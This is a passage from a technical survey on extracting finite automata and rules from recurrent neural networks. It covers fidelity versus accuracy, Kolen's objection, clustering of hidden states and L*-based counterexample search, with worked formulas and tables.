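Few papers report next-state agreement. The closest equivalent is the *transitional accuracy* of Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*. They trained networks on about 500 regular languages whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states. For each network, they trained a *decoder*, a classifier that predicts the true DFA's state from a hidden vector. They then decoded the network's current vector, moved the true DFA one step from that state, and compared the result with the state decoded from the network's next vector. This tests the true DFA, not an automaton extracted from the network.

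They also reported *decoding accuracy*, for which the true DFA reads the string from the beginning, as in a free-running comparison. This score was generally not very high, and it fell as the DFAs grew larger. Decoders with curved boundaries did no better than those with flat ones. Both scores improved when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few DFA states into "superstates". Any merging makes decoding easier, and accuracy is always 100% with a single state, so they compared their merges with random ones and found that theirs helped more.

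Michalenko and colleagues interpret the superstates as abstractions that the network has learned. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, the first merges joined states that match the same run of letters at different places in the string. But no two states of a minimal DFA accept the same set of continuations. If the network used the same hidden vectors for both states, it would mislabel some strings, so a superstate may also be a sign that the network has not fully learned the language.

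Other scores have similar names but compare only the outputs, without checking the states in between. One is the "prediction consistency" of *DeepSeer* (2023), a tool that displays a recurrent network as a state diagram. This fidelity score is 99%, 97% and 85% on three language tasks.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that partitioning hidden states can produce illusory finite automata. He starts from the automata-theory definition of a state, under which two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. A partition groups vectors because they are close together now, which does not guarantee that they will give the same outputs for the same future inputs.

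Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units that receives no input and outputs A or B at each step, depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step all of them gave B, and after ten steps all gave A. By step 17 some gave A and others B, and by step 50 they had spread over the full range of states the network visits. The distance between the points grew exponentially until it could grow no further. This is *sensitivity to initial conditions*, a feature of chaotic systems.

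Using smaller regions only postpones the problem. If distances grow by half at every step, making the regions ten times narrower delays the separation by fewer than six steps. Vectors from one region will eventually separate whatever the input, and the extracted machine's transitions will seem random although the network is deterministic. Kolen added that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to distinguish a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

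His other argument is that the type of language an observer finds can depend on how the observer divides up the system's states. For example, an observer might note at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each rotation gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The sequences from wheels of all speeds form a *context-free* language, which no finite automaton can recognise because it would have to remember an unlimited count. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a *context-sensitive* language, which belongs to a more complex class.

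The wheel argument has less force against extraction from networks. Jacobsson mentions Peter Tiňo's point that the argument may be flawed because Kolen divides up time as well as space, whereas recurrent networks already operate in discrete steps. The example also combines wheels of many speeds, while extraction deals with one network at a time. Still, the example shows that extracting a finite automaton does not prove that the network is one, since a method that can only return finite automata will return one for any network.

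Sensitivity to initial conditions is the more serious difficulty. The main theoretical reply is Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996), which proves that a network that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mirror those of the smallest automaton for the task. A suitable partition therefore exists for such a network. But the theorem does not show whether a particular trained network meets this condition, and correct labels on a finite set of strings cannot establish it. Omlin and Giles found that their networks made more errors on longer strings, and attributed this to an internal representation that became less stable with length.

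Jacobsson describes a test by Blair and Pollack, who made the boxes smaller and smaller and counted the states. If the number keeps growing without limit, the network is probably not behaving as a finite automaton. Jacobsson also argues that, because extraction methods are designed to find finite automata, the useful question is how well the automaton approximates the network.

### Do the 130 extractions answer Kolen?

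Wang and colleagues presented their 130 extractions per grammar partly as a response to Kolen. They trained ten networks for each grammar, each with its own random starting value, and extracted from each network using every k from 3 to 15. The extractions succeeded 75% of the time on average. Accuracy varied widely when k was small but became high and stable when k was large enough. They concluded that extraction is "very insensitive to the initial conditions of the hidden layer".

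Half of the runs on grammar 3 failed. Twenty of these failures were inevitable, because the runs used only three or four clusters and the grammar needs five states. That leaves 45 failures among the other 110 runs. Wang and colleagues note that the correct automata they extracted for this grammar had six states, because all their training strings had at least three symbols and the automata reproduced this minimum length. Runs with five clusters were therefore also at a disadvantage.

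The experiment shows that the method usually recovers a simple grammar when k is large, but it does not test Kolen's claim. His "initial conditions" are nearby vectors inside one trained network. Wang and colleagues changed the starting vector before training, so each network could adapt its weights to its own starting point. They did not track whether nearby vectors separated. They also judged success by the ground-truth labels of strings with at most 15 symbols, which gives small differences few steps to grow.

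Their results on longer strings support Kolen's concern. Networks trained on grammar 4 for 40 passes or more labelled all the short test strings correctly, but their accuracy on strings of 200 symbols was below 1%. The automata extracted from them still scored 100%. These automata had recovered the grammar, but they could not have been faithful copies of networks that mislabelled almost every long string. Kolen wrote that a network's actual dynamics may not matter if the network is only a means of finding an automaton. He objected to treating the automaton as an account of how the network works. A free-running comparison of states on long strings would test that account directly.

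### Do clusters match the true states?

In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) examined the assumption behind all these methods, that hidden vectors with the same meaning form clusters. They trained 1,416 networks of four types on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy. As each network read its validation strings, they recorded every hidden vector with the true automaton's state at that moment.

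They then clustered the vectors without using the true states and calculated how mixed each cluster was. If p(q) is the share of a cluster's vectors that belong to true state q, and the automaton has |Q| states, the cluster's *ambiguity* is its entropy:

ambiguity = −Σ p(q) log p(q), with logarithms to base |Q|

A cluster's ambiguity is 0 when all its vectors belong to one state, and 1 when they are spread evenly over all states. For a four-state automaton, a cluster divided equally between two states has an ambiguity of 0.5. A partition's ambiguity is the average over its clusters, weighted by cluster size.

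Ambiguity compares states rather than moves, but the two are closely connected for a network's recorded vectors. If every cluster has an ambiguity of 0, all the vectors in a cluster share one true state, so a given next symbol takes them all to the same true state. They may land in different clusters, but after merging all clusters with the same true state, next-state agreement on those vectors is 100%.

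A linear classifier trained on the true states separated them perfectly in 91% of the networks. Clustering, which doesn't use the true states, did less well. K-means with eight times as many clusters as true states was perfect in 58% of cases. Its average ambiguity was only 0.018, but in the worst case it was 0.67. The need for so many clusters suggests that networks often use several groups of vectors to represent a single state of the smallest automaton. When Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from the perfect clusterings, minimization reduced them to the true ones.

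Mean shift, a clustering method that finds dense regions and determines the number of clusters automatically, was perfect in 1,331 of the 1,350 cases at its finest setting. But it produced up to 1,500 clusters for about 2,500 vectors. Many clusters contained barely more than one vector, so they were almost certain to be pure. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the result.

How clear the clusters were also depended on the type of network and how well it was trained. Gated recurrent units, which control how much of the old hidden state to keep, gave the clearest clusters, and simple networks with unbounded hidden values gave the most ambiguous ones. In three networks followed through training, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. Clusters are thus least reliable in poorly trained networks, whose mistakes an extracted automaton would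 need to reproduce to be faithful.

Muškardin and colleagues concluded that the clusters mostly correspond to true states if the method and its settings are well chosen, but that safety-critical applications cannot rely on clustering alone. Choosing well is harder without a known automaton to check against, and most networks trained on ordinary language have none. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) concluded that clustering is not a reliable way to abstract such networks.

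## How does fidelity to the network differ from accuracy on the ground truth?

An extracted model's fidelity and accuracy differ only because the network makes mistakes. If the network labelled every test input correctly, agreeing with it would be the same as being right, and the two scores would be equal. On inputs that the network gets wrong, the extracted model cannot match both the network and the ground truth. The scores can therefore differ by at most the network's error rate on the test set.

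### Limits on the gap

Let acc(N) and acc(M) be the accuracies of the network and the extracted model on the same test inputs, and let F be the fidelity. Where the two models give the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so these inputs contribute equally to both accuracies. Any difference must come from the inputs on which they disagree, which are a share 1 − F of the test set. Therefore:

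|acc(N) − acc(M)| ≤ 1 − F

If a network is 90% accurate and a model extracted from it has 95% fidelity, the model's accuracy is between 85% and 95%. This range holds for any number of classes, but it does not determine which of the two is more accurate.

The same reasoning limits the gap between the extracted model's own two scores. The network's labels differ from the ground truth on a share 1 − acc(N) of the inputs, so the model's agreement with one set of labels can't differ from its agreement with the other by more than that:

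|F − acc(M)| ≤ 1 − acc(N)

If the network is 99% accurate, the fidelity and accuracy of any model extracted from it are within one point of each other.

The accuracies of two models also constrain how often they agree, even when neither was trained to imitate the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Judged by fidelity, the second model would look like a better copy of the third than the first would, although neither was trained to imitate it.

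With two classes, the three scores determine exactly how the errors overlap. Two wrong models must then have given the same wrong label, so they count as agreeing. If one adds up acc(N), acc(M) and F, an input that both models get right counts three times and every other input counts once. The sum is therefore 1 plus twice the share that both get right, which gives:

both right = (acc(N) + acc(M) + F − 1) / 2

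only the network right = acc(N) − both right

only the extracted model right = acc(M) − both right

both wrong = F − both right

With three or more classes, two wrong models can give different labels, and these formulas no longer hold.

### How many of the network's errors do TREPAN's trees repeat?

Craven and Shavlik published all three scores for TREPAN, their black-box tree extractor, so one can calculate the split. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages and are not the paper's own results.

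| Data set | Both right | Only network right | Only tree right | Both wrong | Share of network's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 80.20 | 4.30 | 1.60 | 13.90 | 90% |
| Voting | 89.45 | 2.75 | 1.35 | 6.45 | 83% |
| Protein coding | 88.95 | 5.15 | 2.45 | 3.45 | 58% |
| Promoters | 81.95 | 8.65 | 5.65 | 3.75 | 40% |

On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of examples. The tree made the same error on 3.75% of examples, or about 40% of the network's mistakes. On heart disease, the tree repeated about 90% of the network's mistakes. The fidelities, 85.7% for promoters and 94.1% for heart disease, differ much less because most agreement occurs on examples that both models get right. Someone who used a promoter tree to find where its network fails would miss most of the failures.

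The last column shows how many errors the models share, but some of these may not come from imitation. A promoter tree that made its mistakes at random would still repeat about 12% of the network's errors, since it is wrong on 12.4% of examples. Two independent models may share many more than that if some examples are hard for both. Stanton and colleagues control for this by training a second imitator on an independent network and measuring its agreement with the first network. If it agrees about as often as the imitator trained on the first network, the agreement comes from both models being good at the task.

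Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes building such a comparison into the score. If D(M, N) is the disagreement between the extracted model and the network, and R is a reference model, then:

skill = 1 − D(M, N) / D(R, N)

A skill of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means imitation no better than the reference. Burger uses squared differences between predicted probabilities, which for labels of 0 and 1 reduce to the share of disagreements. The formula therefore also works for Lal and Mithal's trees, with the tree trained without the network as the reference. On the contraception data, fidelity was 93.6% against 82.0% for the reference, so the skill is 0.64. On the income data, fidelity was higher, at 94.9%, but the reference reached 94.1%, so the skill is only 0.14.

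### Automata that are more accurate than their networks

Omlin and Giles tested how well automata extracted from hidden states recovered the grammar behind the training data. They generated a random minimal DFA with ten states and used it to label 1,000 short strings, half of which it accepted. They trained 25 networks on all of these strings, and 25 more on each of four smaller sets. From each network they extracted DFAs using partitions of different fineness, and kept the "consistent" ones, which labelled the network's whole training set correctly. The table shows the average percentage of errors on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each.

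| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent DFAs | Other consistent DFAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |
| 700 | 7.68 | 0.92 | 6.79 |
| 300 | 25.89 | 12.39 | 24.93 |
| 100 | 47.47 | 37.38 | 40.82 |
| 50 | 60.24 | 41.70 | 40.97 |

With 1,000 training strings, the smallest DFAs mislabelled an average of 0.02% of strings, and their networks mislabelled 4.59%. Omlin and Giles did not report fidelity, but these error rates put it in a narrow range. The DFAs and networks must have disagreed on at least 4.57% of strings, the difference between the rates, and on at most 4.61%, their sum, because two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Average fidelity was therefore between 95.39% and 95.43%. An exact copy of the network would have had 100% fidelity but an error rate of 4.59%. The DFAs were more accurate than such a copy only because they disagreed with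 the network, which also made them less faithful.

The same calculation is much less informative about the other consistent DFAs. They were about as accurate as the networks, but their average fidelity could have been anywhere from 91.0% to 99.8%, depending on how much their errors overlapped with the networks' errors.

Omlin and Giles wrote that the smallest consistent DFA always outperformed the network. Their averages support this in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the other, networks trained on 100 strings had an error rate of 38.09% on strings of up to 15 symbols, compared with 38.19% for the DFAs, a difference well within the margin of error.

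Extraction can improve accuracy because it replaces a drifting hidden vector with a fixed state, which stops small deviations from building up over a long string. But the other DFAs consistent with the training labels also had fixed states, and they were hardly more accurate than the networks. Much of the improvement must have come from choosing the smallest DFA that fitted those labels, which are ground truth. The method also depends on what the network has learned. With only 50 training strings, even the smallest DFAs mislabelled over 40% of the long strings.

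In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) studied more directly when learning an automaton removes errors. They corrupted the answers of randomly generated DFAs and ran an algorithm that builds an automaton by querying the corrupted device for labels. They then checked whether the learned automaton was closer to the original DFA than the corrupted device was.

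When the device gave the wrong label for a random 0.15% of words, the learned automaton differed from the original on 0.027% of words. It differed from the device on 0.174%, so it had removed nearly all the errors. The method broke down at a noise level of about 0.25%, and with 1% of labels flipped, the learned automaton differed from the original on 12.6% of words.

Errors with a pattern were harder to remove. In another experiment, the device also accepted any word whose letter scores added up to zero or less. In one group of tests, this made the device wrong on an average of 0.245% of words. The learned automaton was wrong on 0.396% and differed from the device on 0.262%. By the two-class formulas, it reproduced roughly three quarters of the device's errors. Ye and colleagues conclude that the algorithm copes well with small amounts of random noise but tries to learn structured noise.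 A trained network's errors come from fixed weights, so they probably have some structure, and one cannot count on extraction to remove them.

### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou described the conflict between fidelity and accuracy in 2004. An earlier algorithm he had developed with colleagues could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings. The usual framework for evaluating rules treated both qualities as desirable, so it gave no basis for choosing between the settings.

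Zhou described a *fidelity-accuracy dilemma* that arises when the network gets a new test example wrong. The rules lose accuracy if they give the network's answer and fidelity if they give the correct one. Rules with 100% fidelity must have exactly the network's accuracy, so rules that generalise better than the network can only become perfectly faithful by getting worse at the task.

Zhou traced the conflict between fidelity and accuracy to a confusion between two goals. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the network is only a means of getting an accurate, readable model, so Zhou would judge the rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and ignore fidelity. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand the network itself, so he would replace accuracy with fidelity. He added that rules more accurate than the network are undesirable in this second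 case, because they do not show how the network works.

By this standard, Omlin and Giles's smallest DFAs are excellent grammars but flawed descriptions of the networks they came from. Their selection rule suits their stated aim of approximating the unknown grammar, but it would be the wrong rule for investigating why the networks fail on long strings.

#### How severe is the conflict?

The dilemma applies only to inputs that the network gets wrong. On every other input, a correct answer raises both scores. An extracted model can therefore score twice on the inputs that the network gets right, but only once on the rest:

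F + acc(M) ≤ 2 acc(N) + (1 − acc(N)) = 1 + acc(N)

If the network is 99% accurate, a model extracted from it can score 99% or higher on both fidelity and accuracy. Zhou's claim that high fidelity and high accuracy are often incompatible is therefore strongest for inaccurate networks, because with an accurate network the two goals conflict only over the last few percentage points.

Many extracted models are also too far from this limit for the dilemma to matter much. In the promoters domain, TREPAN's trees were wrong and the network was right on 8.65% of all examples. Correcting those errors would have raised fidelity from 85.7% to 94.35% and accuracy from 87.6% to 96.25%. Zhou's choice between fidelity and accuracy arises only on the 9.4% of examples that the network got wrong.

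#### Can fidelity help someone who only wants accuracy?

Zhou's advice to ignore fidelity makes sense when judging a finished model, but imitating the network can still be a good way to build one. TREPAN trained its trees only on the network's labels, yet they were more accurate than trees trained on the ground truth.

Evidence also comes from *knowledge distillation*, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The student is usually no easier to interpret than the teacher, but its fidelity and accuracy can be measured in the same way. Stanton and colleagues trained image classifiers to imitate a teacher of identical design. As they added training images, the students' fidelity rose but their accuracy fell. The students had been more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only when imitation is imperfect. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of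 three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Closer imitation thus tends to improve accuracy when the teacher is much more accurate than the student would be on its own.

Later results also depend on the setting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the student's improvement when training data are scarce, though fidelity never reached 100%. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On mathematical problems, they found no significant correlation between the students' performance and how often the students gave the teacher's answer. Anyone who wants accuracy should measure it directly because fidelity is an unreliable guide to it.

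*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) gives an example in which the more faithful model is less accurate. The task was to predict medical insurance costs, so the scores are R², the share of variation a model explains, instead of label agreement. A linear model trained to imitate a network explained 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on those costs explained 78%. The inequality for labels does not carry over to R², since the imitating model scored 20 points below the network on actual costs although its fidelity was only 8 points short of perfect.

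However, part of that gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted the models. If both linear models were the best possible fits to the same data, the figures would imply that a linear correction could remove about 85% of the network's squared error, which would be surprising in a well-trained network.

In Eshbaugh's experiment on house prices, the imitation of the network had almost the same fidelity (about 0.65) on typical districts as on the richest tenth, which were absent from training. Its predictions were clearly less accurate than the network's on the typical districts but more accurate on the richest ones.

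#### Is accuracy useless for understanding a network?

Zhou's other recommendation, to drop accuracy when studying the network itself, goes too far. Accuracy should not be the target, but one needs both models' accuracies to work out how many of the network's errors the extracted model repeats. Without them, one could not tell from the promoter trees' fidelity of 85.7% that they fail to reproduce 60% of the network's mistakes. It is even better to report fidelity separately on the inputs the network gets right and those it gets wrong.

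High fidelity also does not guarantee understanding. Zhou's stated goal is to learn how the network works, but label agreement compares only its answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this agreement *external* fidelity and points out that a model can have it without making decisions the way the original does. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly reports that when open language models were used as stand-ins for closed ones, matching predictions did not imply matching attributions, which describe how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. Zhou's criteria for understanding a network therefore need a check on the network's process, such as next-state agreement.

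#### Does every project have to choose?

Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, endorses Zhou's view and says that there is no coherent halfway point between the two goals. On this view, one should optimise for accuracy if the aim is to replace the network and for fidelity if the aim is to keep it. Bewley calls a readable model that generalises better than the network "an actively bad result" when the aim is fidelity, since it may hide the network's limitations.

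Bewley extends the argument to agents, which are systems that choose actions in a changing environment. An agent has no list of correct actions to serve as ground truth, so total reward replaces accuracy. Fidelity also becomes ambiguous, because one wrong action can lead the imitation into situations that the original agent would never reach. The score therefore depends on whether one measures agreement in the situations the original encounters or in those the imitation encounters.

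Experiments with simulated cars show how far the two measures can diverge. Bewley and colleagues extracted decision trees from driving programs and counted crashes. The largest trees matched over 99.9% of the original programs' actions on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A rare disagreement can matter greatly if it happens at a dangerous moment or leads the car into situations missing from the tree's training data.

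*Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) distinguishes the same two purposes and reports mainly fidelity, because its aim is to explain the original classifier. But the claim that no compromise makes sense seems too strong. A hospital might want a readable model that is accurate enough to use and close enough to its existing network to help staff check the network's decisions. It can set minimums for both fidelity and accuracy, provided that it reports them separately and does not treat one as evidence of the other.

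### An accurate network with an unfaithful automaton

The automata were better than the networks in Omlin and Giles's experiment, but worse in Wang and colleagues' noise test, which used four flipped training labels. On grammar 7 of that test, the multiplicative integration network had 0.99 accuracy, but its automaton had only 0.40 fidelity.

If both figures come from the same test strings, then by the second inequality above the automaton's accuracy was within 0.01 of its fidelity, between 0.39 and 0.41. The automaton therefore mislabelled about 60% of the strings, and the network about 1%. Even a single-state automaton could have agreed with the network more often. The one that accepts every string and the one that rejects every string always give opposite answers, so one of them must agree with the network on at least half of any test set. The better of the two would probably have scored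 far above half here, since Wang and colleagues describe the data for grammar 7 as very unbalanced.

Wang and colleagues blamed the network's sensitivity to noise, but fidelity rose with the number of clusters, which does not affect the network. The network evidently distinguished between hidden vectors that the main test's 20 clusters grouped together.

Noise may still have contributed indirectly by moving the hidden vectors for different states closer together, so that the network's output could still distinguish them but k-means could not. The same type of network gave the second most reliable extractions of the five types when the training labels were clean, which supports this explanation. But the noise test was a single trial, and an unlucky clustering could have had the same effect. Separating these causes would require training many networks with and without the flipped labels and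 extracting automata from all of them with the same settings.

### Testing networks with one-symbol edits

Wang and colleagues also looked for network errors on much longer strings. For grammars 3, 4 and 7, they drew random 200-symbol strings that the network labelled the same way as the ground-truth DFA. They then inserted, deleted or replaced one symbol, keeping only edits that left the DFA's label unchanged. A string passed if none of these edits changed the network's label. They ran 30 trials, each with 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings.

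Nearly every score was 0.96 or higher. The exception was the Elman network on grammar 3, which scored 1.00 on rejected strings but only 0.04 on accepted ones. So for about 96% of the accepted strings, at least one harmless edit made the network reject the string.

A single mislabelled edit is enough for a string to fail, so the network could fail on 96% of strings and still have a high average accuracy on the edited strings. Suppose that each string had 200 harmless edits and the network had an independent 1.6% chance of mislabelling each one. The chance of passing all 200 would be 0.984²⁰⁰, or about 4%.

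In the noise test, the automaton extracted from an Elman network on grammar 3 had a fidelity of 1.00. The length-200 test may have used a different network, so the two results together do not show that a perfectly faithful automaton missed a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues describe the networks in that test only as well trained, and do not say whether their training data included the flipped labels.

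If extraction from that Elman network recovered grammar 3 exactly, the automaton would label every edited string correctly. Given the length-200 result, it would therefore disagree with the network on at least one variant of about 96% of the accepted strings. Anyone who used this perfect model of the grammar to judge the network would wrongly conclude that harmless edits never change the network's answer.

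## How can a high score hide a wrong automaton, and how are disagreements found?

An automaton can misrepresent a network and still score close to 100% if the strings on which they disagree are rare. A random test set often misses such failures. Wang and colleagues found the Elman network's weakness by searching for it one edit at a time.

One example is the language of balanced parentheses over 28 symbols: the letters a to z and the two parentheses. Every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one, as in a(b()c), and letters can go anywhere. No finite automaton recognises the whole language, because parentheses can nest to any depth, but an automaton can be correct up to a fixed depth.

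There are 28⁶ (about 482 million) strings of length 6. If a network labelled all of them correctly, four imperfect automata would score as follows.

| Automaton | Disagreements at length 6 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects any string with a parenthesis | 6,874,925 | 98.57% |
| Correct up to depth 1 | 10,144 | 99.998% |
| Correct up to depth 2 | 1 | 99.9999998% |
| Correct up to depth 3 | 0 | 100% |

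The automaton in the top row does not check whether parentheses match, but it scores well because 64% of the strings contain none and most of the others are unbalanced. Only one string of length 6, ((())), shows that the depth-2 automaton is wrong, because no other string of that length is balanced to depth 3. A test on 1,000 random strings has about one chance in 482,000 of including ((())).

### Angluin's L*

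The main methods for finding such disagreements build on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a DFA from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner submits a string and receives its label. In an *equivalence query*, the learner submits a complete DFA and receives a counterexample, unless the DFA is correct on every string. When the teacher is a network, membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string.

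L* keeps the labels in an *observation table*. Each row stands for a prefix, each column stands for a suffix, and each cell holds the label of the string formed by joining the two. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state.

Suppose that the teacher is the imperfect network invented earlier, which rejects strings containing 000 but accepts again after two more 1s. The table starts with the empty string ε as its only suffix. The network accepts ε, 0 and 1, so their rows are identical, and L* proposes a one-state DFA that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample 000. A common version of L* then works out which part of the counterexample caused the error and adds the suffixes 0 and 00. The table now has four different rows:

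| Prefix | ε | 0 | 00 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | One |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Two |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |

To find the transitions, L* also fills in a row for each of these prefixes followed by one more symbol. The row for 001 is 1, 1, 1, so a 1 leads from Two back to Clear. The rows for 0000 and 0001 are all 0s, so Dead leads only to itself. After labelling 19 different strings, L* proposes the correct DFA for grammar 4.

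This DFA still rejects 00011, which the network accepts. If the teacher returns that string, L* adds the suffix 1, which separates 0001 from 000, and proposes a five-state DFA that matches the network exactly. If the teacher finds no counterexample, L* stops at four states.

L* avoids Kolen's main objection to partitions because it groups strings by the labels of their continuations, not by how close their hidden vectors are. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) restates the underlying theorem that the states of the smallest DFA correspond to classes of strings that no continuation can distinguish. If the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds this DFA in time polynomial in the DFA's size and the total length of the counterexamples.

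*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) proves that no learner can succeed with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher answers a wrong proposal with only "no" instead of a counterexample. Suppose the target language contains a single binary string of length 20, which requires a DFA with 22 states. The teacher can keep answering "no" while ruling out at most one of the 1,048,576 possible strings per query. If the learner proposed a DFA that rejects everything, the only possible counterexample would be the target string itself.

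The W-method, used in software testing, is a finite substitute for the equivalence query. It generates a list of test strings from the proposed automaton. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) explains that any system that passes all the tests is equivalent to the automaton, provided it has no more states than the automaton. One usually cannot establish that condition for a network. In the example above, the network needs five states and the proposed DFA has four. The W-method could generate exactly the 19 strings that L* already labelled, and the network would pass every test.

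### Comparing the automaton with a partition

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher for L*. They considered exact equivalence queries likely to be intractable, so they approximated them by comparing L*'s proposed automaton with a second one, built from a partition of the network's hidden states as in Omlin and Giles's algorithm. If the two automata disagree on a string, at least one of them differs from the network, and running the network on that string shows which.

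The search explores both automata side by side:

1. Start from the network's initial hidden vector and the proposed automaton's start state. Feed both the same symbols, and record which automaton state goes with each region of the partition.
2. If the network and the proposed automaton label the current string differently, return that string as a counterexample.
3. If two strings lead to the same region but to different automaton states, find a suffix that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. L* proposes only minimal DFAs, so such a suffix always exists. Add it to both strings and run them through the network.
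4. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either extended string, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and restart the exploration.
5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the automaton.

For example, the partition might put the hidden vectors for 0 and 00 in one region, although the DFA for grammar 4 reaches state One on 0 and state Two on 00. Appending 0 to each string separates these states. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, as the DFA does, so the search splits the region.

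The partition starts as a single region, and most splits add only one more. Weiss and colleagues make these splits with a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the points on either side. With so few regions at the start, the search could accept a tiny, wrong automaton. To prevent this, they make the first split much finer, along as many as ten dimensions, and give the teacher one accepted and one rejected string to try as counterexamples.

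Every counterexample is genuine, because the search checks it on the network. But Weiss and colleagues warn that even when the two automata converge, neither is guaranteed to be equivalent to the network. Suppose the partition puts the imperfect network's vectors for 000 and 0001 in the same region. The four-state DFA is in Dead after both strings and the network rejects both, so there is no conflict. The search continues from only one vector per region, here the one for 000, so it never gets from 0001 to 00011. It therefore accepts the four-state DFA and misses the network's error.

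Weiss and colleagues saw one such failure among 54 networks trained on random regular languages. For a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with an extra memory vector, the search accepted a two-state automaton although the training language needed five states. They report agreement only as an average over three automata, including this one. If the other two agreed perfectly with their networks, this one agreed with its network on about 79% of random strings of length 10 and 73% of the training strings. In 36 of the 54 cases, the search ended with an automaton for exactly the training language.

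### The balanced-parentheses experiment

Weiss and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit network (GRU) and an LSTM on balanced parentheses, using about 44,700 strings each, with nesting up to depth 11. Both networks labelled all their training strings correctly. The team then ran L* on each network for up to 400 seconds, once with their own search and once with a random sampler that tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, shortest first. They call the score accuracy, but it is fidelity on the training set because they measured it against the network.

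| Network | Search | Fidelity | Nesting depth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition-based | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Partition-based | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random | 94.19% | 3 |

The partition-based search returned the counterexamples )), (()), ((())) and so on, and each typically added one more level of nesting to the automaton. On the GRU, the search found each one in less than 11 seconds. The random sampler found )) almost immediately and (()i)ma after 33 seconds, but found no others after that.

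On the LSTM, the random sampler did find a string of depth 3, but it took almost four minutes and the string had 24 symbols: ((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew. Longer strings improve the odds because letters can fill the gaps between parentheses. At length 24, about one string in 13,000 is balanced to depth 3 or more. But Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without helping it generalise, so their method returns the shortest one available.

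The depth-2 automaton's weakness is visible in its fidelity on the training set because more than half of the training strings are balanced. On random strings of length 6, the same automaton would have scored very close to 100%. The experiment used only one network of each type, so the exact scores may not generalise, but the arithmetic behind the random sampler's difficulty applies to other networks because it depends on the language and the sampling method.

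The second-to-last counterexample from the GRU was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the GRU had made no mistakes on its training set. Weiss and colleagues also used k-means with up to 100 clusters to extract automata from both networks. None was correct to any depth, and the best only roughly resembled the language up to depth 3.

### Mistakes behind perfect test scores

The search can also find mistakes in networks. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple e-mail addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. In less than two seconds, the search found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. It also found that the network accepted 2hs.net and 5x.nem. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample except the valid address given to the teacher at the start.

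The test set probably missed these errors because its strings resembled the training strings. Weiss and colleagues generated valid addresses and then altered up to nine characters to produce invalid ones, so short strings without an @ sign would have been uncommon in both sets.

An automaton can have perfect fidelity on a test set and still differ from the network on other strings. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on strings of letters and digits in which the digits 1 to 5 must all appear, in order. The network scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for this language. Since both classified all 22,000 strings correctly, they must have agreed on every one. The search continued for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepted aca11, which the automaton rejects because it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

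### Coverage

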